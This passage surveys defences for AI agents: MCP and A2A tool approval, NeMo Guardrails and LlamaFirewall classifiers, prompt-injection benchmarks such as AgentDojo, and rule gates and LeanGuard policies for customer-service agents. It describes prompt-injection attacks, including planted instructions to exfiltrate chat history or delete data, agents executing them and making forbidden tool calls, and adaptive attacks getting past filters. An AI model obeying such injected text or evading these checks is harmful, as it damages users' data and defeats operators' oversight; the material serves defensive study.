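Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025 and later handed to the Linux Foundation, links agents to each other, while MCP links an agent to tools. An agent publishes a "card" that describes its skills, its address and how to log in. Another agent sends it a task in a message, follows the task's status and receives the results. The two protocols can work together. For example, a travel-booking agent could ask an airline's agent over A2A to cancel a ticket, and the airline's agent could then call its cancellation tool over MCP.

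A gateway can also check A2A messages, but it has less information to check. An MCP call names a function and gives arguments that fit a schema, whereas an A2A task may be a request in ordinary language, such as "get my client out of this booking". The gateway can't tell from that message what the other agent will do. The other agent's tools and reasoning are also hidden from the gateway, so that agent's operator needs a separate check on the tool calls that follow.

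### What deployed servers and hosts do

Most tools meet the protocol's format requirements. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 tools and found that all had a name, a description and an input schema, but only 325 (17.5%) had annotations.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), a census of 98,291 tools on internet servers in the official MCP registry, found that annotations were much more common. The label for destructive tools was filled in for 65.8% of tools, but most of these were also marked read-only, which makes the label meaningless. Only 12.9% of tools had a usable value, and 3.1% were labelled destructive. A single publisher accounted for a large part of the data, so these shares partly reflect one organisation's habits, but a gateway that relied on the labels would still have little information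 about most tools.

Destructive tools are probably far more common than that. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 tools in which those that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of usage between November 2024 and February 2026. Many of these changes are harmless, but the trend makes approval more important.

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined whether a human is asked to approve destructive tool calls. They sampled 1,000 code repositories from the registry and estimated that 90% of destructive tools (95% confidence interval 82–95%) had no confirmation step in the server. Of the 41 open-source hosts and agent development kits they examined, 32 had no approval step by default. When they paired sampled tools with the 25 finished applications among those 41, 60.7% of the pairs let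 a destructive call run without enforced human approval.

The study attributes this partly to server developers and clients each leaving confirmation to the other. The developer of one server for mapping software switched off its confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", but many clients do not. The specification also does not define what a server should do when the host cannot pass its question to the user. Of 168 destructive tools that asked for confirmation by default, 130 could still run in that situation without a human answer. For 100 of these, the model only had to set a confirmation flag.

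The researchers then tested prompt injection with five inexpensive models and four development kits, using a simulated notes service. Four of the models carried out an injected deletion instruction in 479 of 960 runs. The fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never did. Stronger models might resist more often, but on a server with no confirmation step, every deletion that a model attempted succeeded.

The 60.7% figure gives every application equal weight regardless of how many people use it, and it describes default settings, which a developer can change. It falls to 47.5% when seven closed-source applications are included, among them Claude Code and Cursor, whose behaviour the researchers took from documentation. Language models did most of the classification, though two human annotators agreed with them on the type of confirmation for 58 of 60 tools.

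Results on authentication vary widely with the sample:

| Study | Servers | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* | 7,973 found with internet search engines | 41% had no authentication, 30% used OAuth and 29% used fixed keys |
| *Exposed by Design* (2026) | 414 found through eleven sources | 91.8% lacked OAuth |
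| *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) | Sample of 179 addresses from two registries | 94.6% of servers on commercial hosting platforms enforced OAuth at the gateway |

Since authorisation is optional, a server without it does not necessarily violate the specification. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues inspected were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system. In *Exposed by Design*, 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days, which suggests that many were experiments.

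Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in how each server used it. They could only test servers that let new clients register automatically and were not blocked by company access controls, so better-protected servers are probably underrepresented.

Servers can also change after a user has approved them. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the public registry in August 2026 and found that 51.1% of servers with several versions had changed what they advertised between versions, 40.6% silently. In 4.2% of cases, the server's address moved to a different host under the same registry name, and the protocol does not report this to installed clients. Most changes are presumably ordinary updates. A gateway could keep a copy of the approved tool descriptions and addresses and require a new review when they change.

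### One place to check, and one weakness in many places

The main security argument for a common protocol is that an organisation can check all its agents in one place. Without a shared format, each tool would need its own check. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) proposes a gateway as the single enforcement point for authentication, policy and other controls, whichever agents and servers the organisation uses. However, a gateway can add delay and become a single point of failure, according to the same paper.

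*When Neither Side Confirms* offers some support for this argument, although it concerns hosts, not gateways. The researchers calculated what would happen if every host asked for approval unless a tool was marked read-only or non-destructive. For the applications, the share of unapproved pairs would drop from 60.7% to 5.4%. If every host could instead pass on servers' questions, the share would only drop to 56.7%, because few servers send any. The approval rule would not require rewriting thousands of servers, because the calls have a common form. But it would interrupt users more often. For tools that the extractor had flagged but that were not destructive, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. The remaining gap also depends on labels that the servers themselves supply.

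There is also good evidence for the opposing argument, that a shared protocol spreads the same weakness to many systems. All 16 development kits in the study by Yao, Yang and colleagues lacked an approval step by default, so applications built on them also lack one unless their developers add it. Hosting is concentrated too. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* traced 85.5% of reachable servers to Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare also relays traffic for sites hosted elsewhere, so this figure may overstate how many servers it hosts, but an outage or a faulty default there could still affect a large share of them.

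Both arguments are right, because a few shared components determine how most systems behave. Good defaults in those components would protect many users at once, but the current defaults on approval are poor. Corrections also spread more slowly than the original weakness. Zhou and colleagues found flaws related to dynamic client registration in 96.6% of the servers they tested. The July 2026 revision deprecates that mechanism, but under the project's policy deprecated features remain available for at least twelve months, and servers that nobody updates may keep it longer.

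## Classifiers that screen text in NeMo Guardrails and LlamaFirewall

NeMo Guardrails, from the chip company NVIDIA, and LlamaFirewall, from Meta, are open-source toolkits that place judges and other checks around a model. A judge is a classifier or language model that estimates whether text or an action breaks a rule. Developers use judges for questions that a gateway can't settle by checking a list, as it can with a tool's name. One such question is whether an email contains a prompt injection. A judge can be wrong, so it matters how often it errs and on what kind of input.

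### Rails in NeMo Guardrails

Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, presented the toolkit as a program that sits between the user and the model. Developers write its rules, called rails, in a small language named Colang. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five kinds, of which input and output rails are the most common:

| Rail | What it acts on | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The user's message, before the model reads it | Block jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions) or mask personal data |
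| Dialogue | The course of the conversation | Keep the bot to a set sequence of steps |
| Retrieval | Documents fetched to help the model answer | Drop passages the developer does not trust |
| Execution | Tool calls and their results | Check what goes into a tool and what comes out |
| Output | The model's reply | Check facts or remove sensitive data |

A rule in Colang takes the form of a flow, which is a sequence of steps. In its guide to input rails, NVIDIA builds a bot that answers employees' questions about their company. With shortened names, the bot's input rail looks like this:

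```text
define flow check message
  $allowed = execute check_message
  if not $allowed
    bot refuse to respond
    stop
```

Suppose an employee tells the bot to ignore its instructions and reveal them:

1. Before the bot's model sees the message, the flow runs the check. The check puts the message into a prompt with ten company rules, such as a ban on abusive language, and asks a language model whether to block it.
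2. The language model answers "Yes", so the value of `$allowed` is false.
3. The bot sends a standard refusal, and "stop" ends the processing. The bot's model never receives the message.

When the employee asks how many vacation days they get, the judge answers "No" and the message goes on to the bot. In NVIDIA's run, this took two model requests and 1.26 seconds, compared with one request and 0.42 seconds for the blocked message. The bot gave the wrong number of days, but the input rail worked correctly, because it only checks the question.

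The flow guarantees that a refusal follows a negative verdict, but a language model produces the verdict. Dialogue rails also depend on a model, which writes a short label for each user message, such as "ask question about benefits", using similar examples from the developer. If the label matches one of the developer's flows, that flow determines the next step. Otherwise the model does.

Rebedea and colleagues tested input and output rails together on equal numbers of harmful and helpful requests. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the system blocked close to 99% of the harmful requests, compared with 93% without the rails. It also blocked 2% of the helpful requests. The model is now very old, and the test used chat requests rather than agent actions. The developers advised against using NeMo Guardrails as the only safeguard.

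### What NeMo checks in tool traffic

NeMo Guardrails began as a toolkit for conversations and still covers tools only partially. NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library* warns that input rails do not check tool results. An injection in a web page or a booking record can therefore reach the model unscreened. NVIDIA recommends output rails as a remedy, but checking the model's reply doesn't help if the injection leads to another tool call instead.

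A newer, experimental engine that developers have to switch on adds two checks. According to NVIDIA's *Tool Calling*, the first blocks a call unless it names a declared tool and its arguments fit the schema. The second blocks a tool result unless it belongs to an earlier call and has the right structure. Neither check covers the meaning of the content, so a call to cancel Sophia Taylor's ticket would pass the first, and a booking record with an injected instruction would pass the second.

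Both checks fail closed, but misspelling a tool check's name in the configuration can switch them off. The toolkit then falls back to the older engine, which runs neither check, and only logs a warning. An optional setting makes it raise an error instead. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.24 fixed a related problem in which the toolkit treated a content-safety check as successful when it could not read the judge's response. In both cases the developer believes the check is running, but it fails Anderson's second requirement, that the system invoke it on every access.

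Companies can also run the rails at an MCP gateway. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes such a setup, in which a developer defines the rails once for the tool calls of several agents. This makes it more likely that calls are checked, but the accuracy of the checks still depends on the model that judges them.

### The three parts of LlamaFirewall

Meta built LlamaFirewall for agents and uses it in its own products. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI travel agent that reads a review site where an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the user's chat history to an outside address. Two of the toolkit's three parts could stop this attack.

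PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that scores user messages and tool results. If the score of the review page exceeds a threshold, the page never reaches the agent. The classifier is designed to detect explicit jailbreak techniques, such as text that tells a model to disregard its instructions. Its first version was also meant to detect subtler attempts to change an agent's goal, but this produced too many false alarms because the classifier had no information about what the user wanted. The main version has 86 million parameters and takes 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens on a data-centre chip. A version with 22 million parameters takes 19 milliseconds.

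AlignmentCheck uses a much larger language model to compare the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's request. For example, if an agent asked to plan a beach holiday starts summarising the chat history for a stranger, AlignmentCheck should stop it before it sends anything. In Meta's own tests it detected over 80% of hijacked runs and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of the others, but Meta still called it experimental.

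The third part, CodeShield, uses fixed rules rather than a language model to search the code an agent writes for known insecure patterns. For example, a coding agent might copy an insecure database query from a popular forum post. The post contains no prompt injection, so the other two parts have nothing to flag, but CodeShield rejects the code and the agent tries again. Most scans take about 60 milliseconds, and around 10% of inputs need a slower second scan. On hand-labelled code samples, 96% of CodeShield's warnings were correct, but it missed 21% of the insecure samples.

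### Meta's AgentDojo results and a later test

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated offices, banks and travel agencies. They scanned public records of ten models attempting the tasks, message by message, rather than running agents themselves. Each model had attempted the tasks once without an attack and once with a single type of injection. They counted an attack as stopped if a scanner flagged a run in which it had succeeded, and a task as failed if a scanner flagged a run without an attack in which the agent had completed it.

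| Guard | Attack success | Benign task success | Successful attacks missed | Completed tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.63% | 47.73% | | |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.53% | 47.01% | 43% | 1.5% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.89% | 43.09% | 16% | 10% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.68% | 10% | 11% |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two. For instance, turning both scanners on cut the attack success rate from 17.63% to 1.75%, so about 10% of the attacks that would have worked still did. The agents also failed about one in nine of the tasks they would otherwise have completed.

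Combining the scanners helped less than it could have because they miss some of the same attacks. Together they let through 10% of the attacks, but would have let through about 7% (16% of 43%) if their errors were unrelated.

Replaying old records also cannot show whether an agent would recover after a block or how an attacker would respond to the scanners. The developers note that AgentDojo covers a narrow class of attacks and that PromptGuard 2 may not be enough against others.

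*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) studies injections that take effect only when a trigger occurs. The paper tested the released version of PromptGuard 2 on 8,002 texts. At its default threshold, the classifier caught 13.6% of the attacks and flagged 0.08% of the harmless texts. On Meta's private set of English jailbreaks, it had caught 97.5% at a false-block rate of 1%.

Part of the gap probably comes from the type of attack, since Meta designed PromptGuard 2 for explicit jailbreaks. The threshold explains much of the rest. A randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless text 93% of the time, so the classifier could tell many of them apart. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also block more harmless text. Further training on the new attacks closed most of the gap, but it raised the false-block rate on Wikipedia text from 0% to 47%, while the rate for every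 other source stayed at or below 3%. A developer who retrains a classifier therefore needs to test it again on each kind of text the agent reads.

No one seems to have independently tested AlignmentCheck or CodeShield yet. This matters most for AlignmentCheck, which accounts for most of the protection in Meta's results.

### Filters at the tool boundary

A judge that can only flag a tool result forces a choice between keeping all of it and losing all of it. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, instead tested two filters that rewrite what passes between the agent and its tools. Each filter is a language model with a fixed prompt:

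- The Minimizer receives the user's task, the tool's description and the arguments the agent wants to send. It removes any private information that the task does not require.
- The Sanitizer receives the user's task and the tool's result. It returns a version without suspected injections, and the agent sees only this version.

If someone had planted an instruction in Taylor's booking record, the Sanitizer should pass on her fare and insurance status but not the instruction.

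The researchers used GPT-4o, now an old model, and a version of AgentDojo with 949 attacked cases. The detector in the table is a separate classifier that flags prompt injections.

| Defence | Task success without attack | Task success under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
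| Both filters | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |

The Sanitizer worked best on its own. Adding the Minimizer gave no further protection on this benchmark and sometimes removed information that a tool needed. The detector halved task success even without an attack. On τ-bench, the source of the airline service desk, it reduced task success from 51.7% to 6.9%. One likely cause is that the detector flags ordinary text that resembles an instruction. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that most false positives in its own tests came from such text, such as technical documentation that describes system commands.

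Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim perfect security on four benchmarks, which slightly overstates their results. With the Sanitizer, attack success fell from 56.1% to 0% on a version of τ-bench with added attacks, and from 8.3% to 0.3% on InjecAgent, a set of simulated tool calls. On Agent Security Bench, it fell only from 68.8% to 16.3%. The researchers attribute the remaining successes to the benchmark, which counts any use of certain tools as a successful attack, even when the tool does something harmless.

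### The case that the benchmarks are too weak

If a language model with one prompt can reach nearly 0% attack success, the attacks may simply be too easy. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined the benchmarks and found several faults:

- Some AgentDojo injections overwrite data that the task requires, such as the amounts on a bill. The agent then fails the task even if it ignores the attacker. Some scoring rules are also too strict, for example when they require exactly one new message in an inbox. After corrections, the task success of an undefended agent under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.
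- Agent Security Bench adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection, even if the agent did not choose them. When the researchers stopped this, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.
- The same benchmark measures task success by whether the agent called the expected tools. One model got full marks by calling every available tool.
- InjecAgent does not measure task success at all, so a filter that deleted every tool result would look perfect.

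The first of these faults makes attacks look more disruptive than they are, and the last hides the drawbacks of a defence. A larger problem is that the attacks are mostly fixed texts with recognisable tags or phrases, which Debenedetti and colleagues considered easy to defend against. Adaptive testing has lowered the measured protection of many published defences. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, it raised attack success from 0% to 30% against the Sanitizer and from 8% to 75.5% against PromptArmor, an earlier filter.

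Defenders of screening reply that it still makes attacks harder. Bhagwatkar and colleagues point out that getting past the Sanitizer took a much more capable attacker than those in the standard benchmarks. Chennabasappa and colleagues likewise describe their scanners as an extra obstacle for attackers and a last layer behind other defences.

A filter is worth using because many attackers will put in little effort, but it is less dependable where an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1.75% chance of success, the figure for LlamaFirewall's two scanners, an attacker would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Other layers then have to limit the damage. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) argues that filtering alone usually cannot make an agent with broad access to tools safe. The developer should first restrict the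 agent's tools and credentials, which also makes the remaining checks simpler.

### Harmful text and harmful actions

Another common type of classifier, the moderation classifier, looks for harmful content rather than attacks. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known example. Meta built the original version by tuning a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer "safe" or "unsafe" (*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*, 2024). Developers can give it their own categories of harm, but *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) cautions that its verdicts depend on how well the model understands those categories.

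Such a classifier can misjudge an agent's actions because it treats safety, in the words of *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), "as a property of text in isolation", while the harm of an action lies in its effect. A call to cancel a reservation contains no violent or offensive language, even when cancelling is wrong, as it is for Taylor's ticket but not for a business-class one. To tell the two cases apart, the classifier would need to know the fare, the insurance and the airline's rules. It could also flag a harmless action because of its wording, such as using the Linux command "kill" to stop a frozen program.

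In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) makes the same argument about a command that deletes every file on a computer, saying that Llama Guard's verdict will depend on the text around the command rather than on the deletion being irreversible. *ToolSafe* (2026) treats harmless tools with risky arguments as a separate category of unsafe behaviour, alongside malicious user requests, prompt injections and harmful tools.

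Tests of Llama Guard on chat requests suggest that its output depends heavily on the subject of a text. In *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), adding it as a filter to a small Llama model raised accuracy on four sets of harmful requests from 35–53% to 89–100%, but lowered accuracy on a set of harmless requests about sensitive subjects from 13.6% to at most 2.6%. The model did badly on the harmless requests even without the filter, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use.

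Koch's review cites WebGuard, a study in which leading models without specialised safeguards recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites. *Mind the GAP*, also cited there, found that a model's safe behaviour in text does not reliably carry over to its tool calls. Guards designed for actions can do better. Koch reports that ToolSafe's check on each step reduced harmful tool calls under attack by 65% on average and improved the completion of ordinary tasks by roughly 10%, though this result comes from ToolSafe's own developers.

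*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes two newer benchmarks, TraceSafe and ATBench, that test judges on complete records of tool calls, including risks that only emerge over several steps. For example, reading customer data and sending an email can each be harmless, even when doing one after the other leaks the data. TraceSafe runs existing guard models on such records, while AgentDoG is a guard trained specifically to assess them.

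*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tests agent safety and guardrail effectiveness in 580 scenarios across six domains. It ran six models that are no longer the newest, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, on software that companies use in production. The best configuration was 74.8% accurate overall. In 52–57% of the stronger models' failures, the model left out a tool call that the task required, so a guard that inspects text or proposed actions would have had nothing to block.

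AgentTrust, Yang's alternative to a moderation classifier, judges the action itself. It compares each command with 170 rules about features such as deletion or access to passwords, and a language model can review unclear cases. The rules gave the expected verdict in 95.0% of 300 scenarios Yang wrote, and in 96.7% of a further 630. Yang revised the rules before the second result, so it does not show how they would perform on new cases. Rules like these work only when the danger is visible in the command, and it is not visible in a call to cancel Taylor's ticket.

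## Rule checks on the tool calls of customer-service agents

An airline's database holds the facts that determine whether a customer may cancel a ticket, so ordinary code can look them up and apply the policy before the agent's cancellation call runs. Several research groups have built such checks for customer-service agents and tested them on τ-bench or τ²-bench.

### Tools that carry out forbidden calls

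τ²-bench covers three invented companies: the airline, an online shop and a telecoms provider. *τ²-Bench* describes an airline database with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has six tools that read the database and six that change it, and there are 50 tasks. For the airline and the shop, the benchmark compares the final database with the correct one and checks whether the customer received the required information. The telecoms customers have tools of their own, for example to switch off airplane mode on a phone, and the benchmark checks whether the fault is gone.

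Small differences in scores on this benchmark mean little. The simulated customer had an error rate of 40% in the shop's tasks, including 12% critical errors. The tasks also contained mistakes, and *MAD-OPD* (2026) reports that the latest release fixes more than 75 of them for the airline and the shop.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, call a tool "policy-permissive" if it carries out any well-formed call, even one that the policy forbids. The shop's cancellation tool checks that the order is still pending and that the reason is valid, so a forbidden call returns an error and the agent can correct itself. The airline's cancellation tool is permissive because it only checks that the reservation exists. A forbidden call succeeds, and nothing in the transcript shows that anything went wrong. When Reddy and colleagues ran an agent with the small model gpt-4o-mini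 on the airline's tasks, 78% of its failures were silent in this way.

### Four gates for the airline

A gate is a function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and the current state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject". It only reads data and does not call a language model, so the same inputs always give the same verdict. A simplified gate for cancellations, without the clause about insurance, could look like this:

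```python
def cancellation_gate(tool, args, db):
    if tool != "cancel_reservation":
        return "allow"
    r = db.reservations[args["reservation_id"]]
    if r.partly_flown:
        return "reject: part of the trip has been flown"
    if (r.cabin == "business" or r.airline_cancelled
            or r.hours_since_booking <= 24):
        return "allow"
    return "reject: the fare rules do not allow cancellation"
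```

For Taylor's basic-economy ticket, the function reaches the last line, so the harness does not run the cancellation. The agent receives the reason instead of a result.

Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates for the airline and later compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a block as correct if the reference solution did not include the call.

| Gate | What it blocks | Calls blocked | Correct blocks |
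|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a reservation that is not eligible | 161 | 100% |
| Read before write | Changing a record the agent has not looked up | 90 | 78% |
| Baggage | Charging wrongly for free bags, or removing bags against the policy | 42 | 5% |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 100% |

With all four gates, gpt-4o-mini's success rate on the 50 tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, over five runs per task. A replication with 15 new runs per task showed almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks solved in all five original runs rose from 8% to 26%, which matters to a company whose agent gets one attempt per customer.

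Most of the improvement came on the 26 tasks in which at least one gate blocked a call, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. In one task, the customer gives false information about timing to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, because the gate checks the booking itself rather than the customer's account of it. Agents without the gates did so in at most one of 16.

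A stronger model, GPT-5.2, also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%. Nobody has replicated this result, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. Neither model is current. Still, the gates blocked calls in 43 of the 250 GPT-5.2 runs, so the problem is not limited to small models.

The baggage gate shows that code can enforce a rule reliably and still enforce the wrong rule. Of its 42 blocks, 40 stopped a change that the reference solution makes. (The paper does not give the gate's false-block rate.)

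Reddy and colleagues attribute almost the whole gain to the cancellation gate, but their own test supports this less clearly. They started with five gates, the four above and one for basic-economy tickets, and removed one at a time. Without the cancellation gate, success fell by only 2 points. Removing any of the other gates raised success by 3 to 6 points, even the passenger gate, whose blocks were all correct. Differences of this size may be noise, but correct blocks might also plausibly fail to help because the agent still has to find a permitted way to finish the task. In one task, the agent repeatedly ran into the same gate and failed all five runs.

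Gates didn't help where the tools already enforced the rules. On eight of the shop's tasks, successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64 with gates, partly because a bug in one gate blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. An operator who controls the tool's code can put the rule there. A separate gate is more useful when another organisation runs the tool or when several agents need different rules.

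The researchers wrote and tested the gates on the same 50 tasks, which is the study's main weakness. They also did not test whether a more forceful prompt would have worked just as well. Some of the gain may come from the error message, which identifies the rule the agent broke.

### Permits, requirements and forbids in LeanGuard

Some of the airline's rules depend on earlier events in the conversation. For example, the customer must agree to a change before the agent makes it. A gate with access only to the current database cannot check this. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also records earlier events. It is written in Lean 4, a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs for a computer to check.

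A LeanGuard policy has three kinds of rules. A permit marks a call as belonging to an allowed class, and a call without a permit fails by default. A requirement is a condition that must also hold. A forbid blocks the call whatever else is true. With permits p, requirements r and forbids f that apply to a call, the decision is:

allow ⇔ (p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ (¬f₁ ∧ ¬f₂ ∧ …) ∧ no evaluation error

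In words, at least one permit and every requirement must hold, no forbid may apply, and the system must be able to evaluate the rules without an error. For Taylor's cancellation, this works out as follows:

1. The cancellation tool is one of the airline agent's tools, so the permit holds.
2. The agent has identified Taylor, the reservation is hers, and the agent looked it up earlier. These requirements hold.
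3. Suppose she has also confirmed the cancellation. That requirement holds too.
4. The ticket has to be eligible for cancellation. It is not, so LeanGuard refuses the call.

Rules about earlier events use three operators. ONCE means a matching event happened at some point, such as the agent looking up the reservation. PREVIOUS means a condition held at the last relevant event. SINCE means a condition has held continuously since an earlier event, as when a customer gave approval and has not withdrawn it. A developer can limit each operator to a time window or to events about the same customer or booking.

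LeanGuard takes its facts from the database and its own event record, never from the text of a tool result. In the paper's main example, an injected note leads a shop's agent to try to charge the price difference for an exchange to an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard blocks the call because the record contains no confirmation from the customer and the card is not on the customer's account. The agent then asks the customer, who confirms the exchange, and LeanGuard allows the corrected call.

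### What the proof covers

Sankar and colleagues defined what the rules mean in formal logic, separately from the program that evaluates them. They proved that, for every policy and every possible history, the program allows a call exactly when the formula above is true. The computer checks the proofs once, when a developer builds the policy, so they don't delay individual calls.

This rules out a class of bugs, such as a program that handles SINCE incorrectly in an unusual sequence of events. But the guarantee for a real deployment depends on four assumptions:

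- The rules express what the company actually wants.
- The software that reads the database reports its contents correctly.
- Every call that matters passes through LeanGuard, which developers have to establish separately.
- The records of what customers confirmed are accurate.

A proof about the evaluator cannot reveal a mistake in the rules. If Reddy and colleagues had written their baggage rule in Lean, LeanGuard would have enforced it with a proof and still blocked the same correct changes.

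### How much LeanGuard stops

Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 τ²-bench tasks. Without LeanGuard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With LeanGuard, they made none. This follows from the design, because LeanGuard blocked calls using the same rules that defined which calls were forbidden.

On ordinary work, task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when LeanGuard gave the agent a reason for each refusal, a difference that could be chance. Success rose by about 2.5 points for both the airline and the telecoms provider but fell by 7.9 points for the shop. The shop's tools already enforce many rules, so LeanGuard had less to add there. One of LeanGuard's rules was also stricter than the shop's policy, allowing only one modification per order, and this rule contributed to 158 refusals.

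The researchers also tested LeanGuard on seven of the 14 kinds of application in DTap, a benchmark that attacks agents with direct and indirect prompt injections. The deployment was read-only, meaning the agent had permission to read the customer's own records and public data but not to change anything.

| | All seven domains | Without medical | Telecoms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack success | 57.9% → 5.9% | 59.9% → 2.5% | 55.1% → 2.4% |
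| Indirect attack success | 22.3% → 3.8% | 15.4% → 4.5% | 13.0% → 1.2% |
| Benign task success | 53.1% → 12.5% | 60.2% → 24.3% | 75.1% → 75.3% |

With LeanGuard, most attacks failed, and so did most ordinary tasks. Of the 1,918 benign cases that an agent solved only without LeanGuard, 992 were medical cases in which it refused to register the patient. Another 810 needed a change that nobody had authorised, such as a booking or an email. In telecoms, where ordinary tasks rarely need changes, the agent solved no fewer of them with LeanGuard.

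The losses come from the permissions the researchers chose, and a company could grant more. But an agent that cannot change anything will do less damage, and removing its write tools at a gateway might have achieved much the same. The DTap results therefore provide little evidence about whether LeanGuard can separate harmful changes from legitimate ones. Sankar and colleagues accept that the read-only setting overstates the protection. The rates also leave out 10% of the runs without LeanGuard and 14% of those with it, because the benchmark could not score them.

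LeanGuard allowed no call that changed data in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded. The harm came from what the agent told the customer, such as a false statement about company policy or a request for card details under a pretext. Among attacks on customer-service and travel agents that the benchmark judged only by the agent's reply, LeanGuard lowered the success rate from 41.0% to 30.2%. To stop these attacks, a company would need to check the agent's final answer.

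### Explaining or repairing a refused call

An agent told only that its call did not run will often try it again. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen model made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 different actions. When LeanGuard's message included the broken rule and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm, blocked calls across all five models fell from 983 to 719. The share of refused actions that agents later completed properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. This share should not be expected to approach 100%, because the policy forbids many of these actions and others had already been done.

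LeanGuard can also search for a permitted version of a refused call. Suppose 60 of an account's budget of 100 is already spent, and the agent tries to spend another 70. If the task allows a smaller amount, the search can propose 40 and prove that the policy accepts it. In the τ²-bench runs, 252 calls were refused because of their argument values. The search found a provably permitted alternative for 88 of them (35%), typically in two milliseconds.

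The repairs came after the runs had ended, so no agent received one. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same correction itself. Of those 22 tasks, 16 succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. The difference is encouraging, but agents that find the right correction may be doing better on the task overall.

A permitted call also may not be what the customer wants. In 64 of the 88 repairs, the search redirected a refund to the original payment method. A customer who asked for the money elsewhere might prefer to keep the goods. For restaurant orders, Li advises asking the customer instead of repairing the order automatically, and that advice applies here too.

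### Failing open and failing closed

A check can crash before it produces a result, for instance because a database field is missing. The gates by Reddy and colleagues fail open. If a gate crashes, the harness records the error and lets the call run, so that faulty gates do not wrongly block calls. LeanGuard fails closed and refuses the call.

Failing closed takes some care to implement. Suppose a rule allows a cancellation if the customer has not yet flown any part of the trip. If the flight status is missing, a carelessly written program might treat "flown" as false and allow the cancellation. LeanGuard distinguishes a false condition from one it could not evaluate, and it refuses the call when evaluation fails, whether the rule requires the condition to be true or false.

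On τ²-bench, 72 of LeanGuard's 1,702 blocked calls came from a fault in how its software handled prices. On DTap, it blocked 5,792 calls whose effects it could not determine, almost half of them general shell commands. Only 103 of the 1,918 lost benign cases began with such a block, and withheld permissions did far more damage to ordinary work.

Failing open is reasonable in an experiment on task success or for calls that only read harmless data. It is hard to justify for cancellations and refunds, because any input that crashes the gate also lets the call through. A developer can make this choice separately for each tool but should monitor errors either way, since a gate that fails open and crashes on every call offers no protection.

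### What different rule languages can express

Whether a check can enforce a rule depends partly on what the rule language can refer to.

| System | What a rule can refer to |
|---|---|
| Progent | The tool's name and arguments |
| AgentSpec | A triggering event and conditions, with a response if they hold |
| Cedar and Rego | The caller, the action, the resource and any data supplied with the request |
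| LeanGuard | The call, the database and past events |
| Agent-C | The call, the database, past calls and their results, and calls that must follow later |

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) aims to give an agent only the permissions its current task needs. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. For example, if a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice sent by email, the agent may at first only search for that email. If the list includes posting a summary on Slack, the model proposes to allow reading emails and posting messages. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, checks whether each change permits anything new. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, while new permissions need approval from a person or a preset rule. If injected text causes the model to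 propose permission to forward the inbox to a stranger, the person or rule can still block it.

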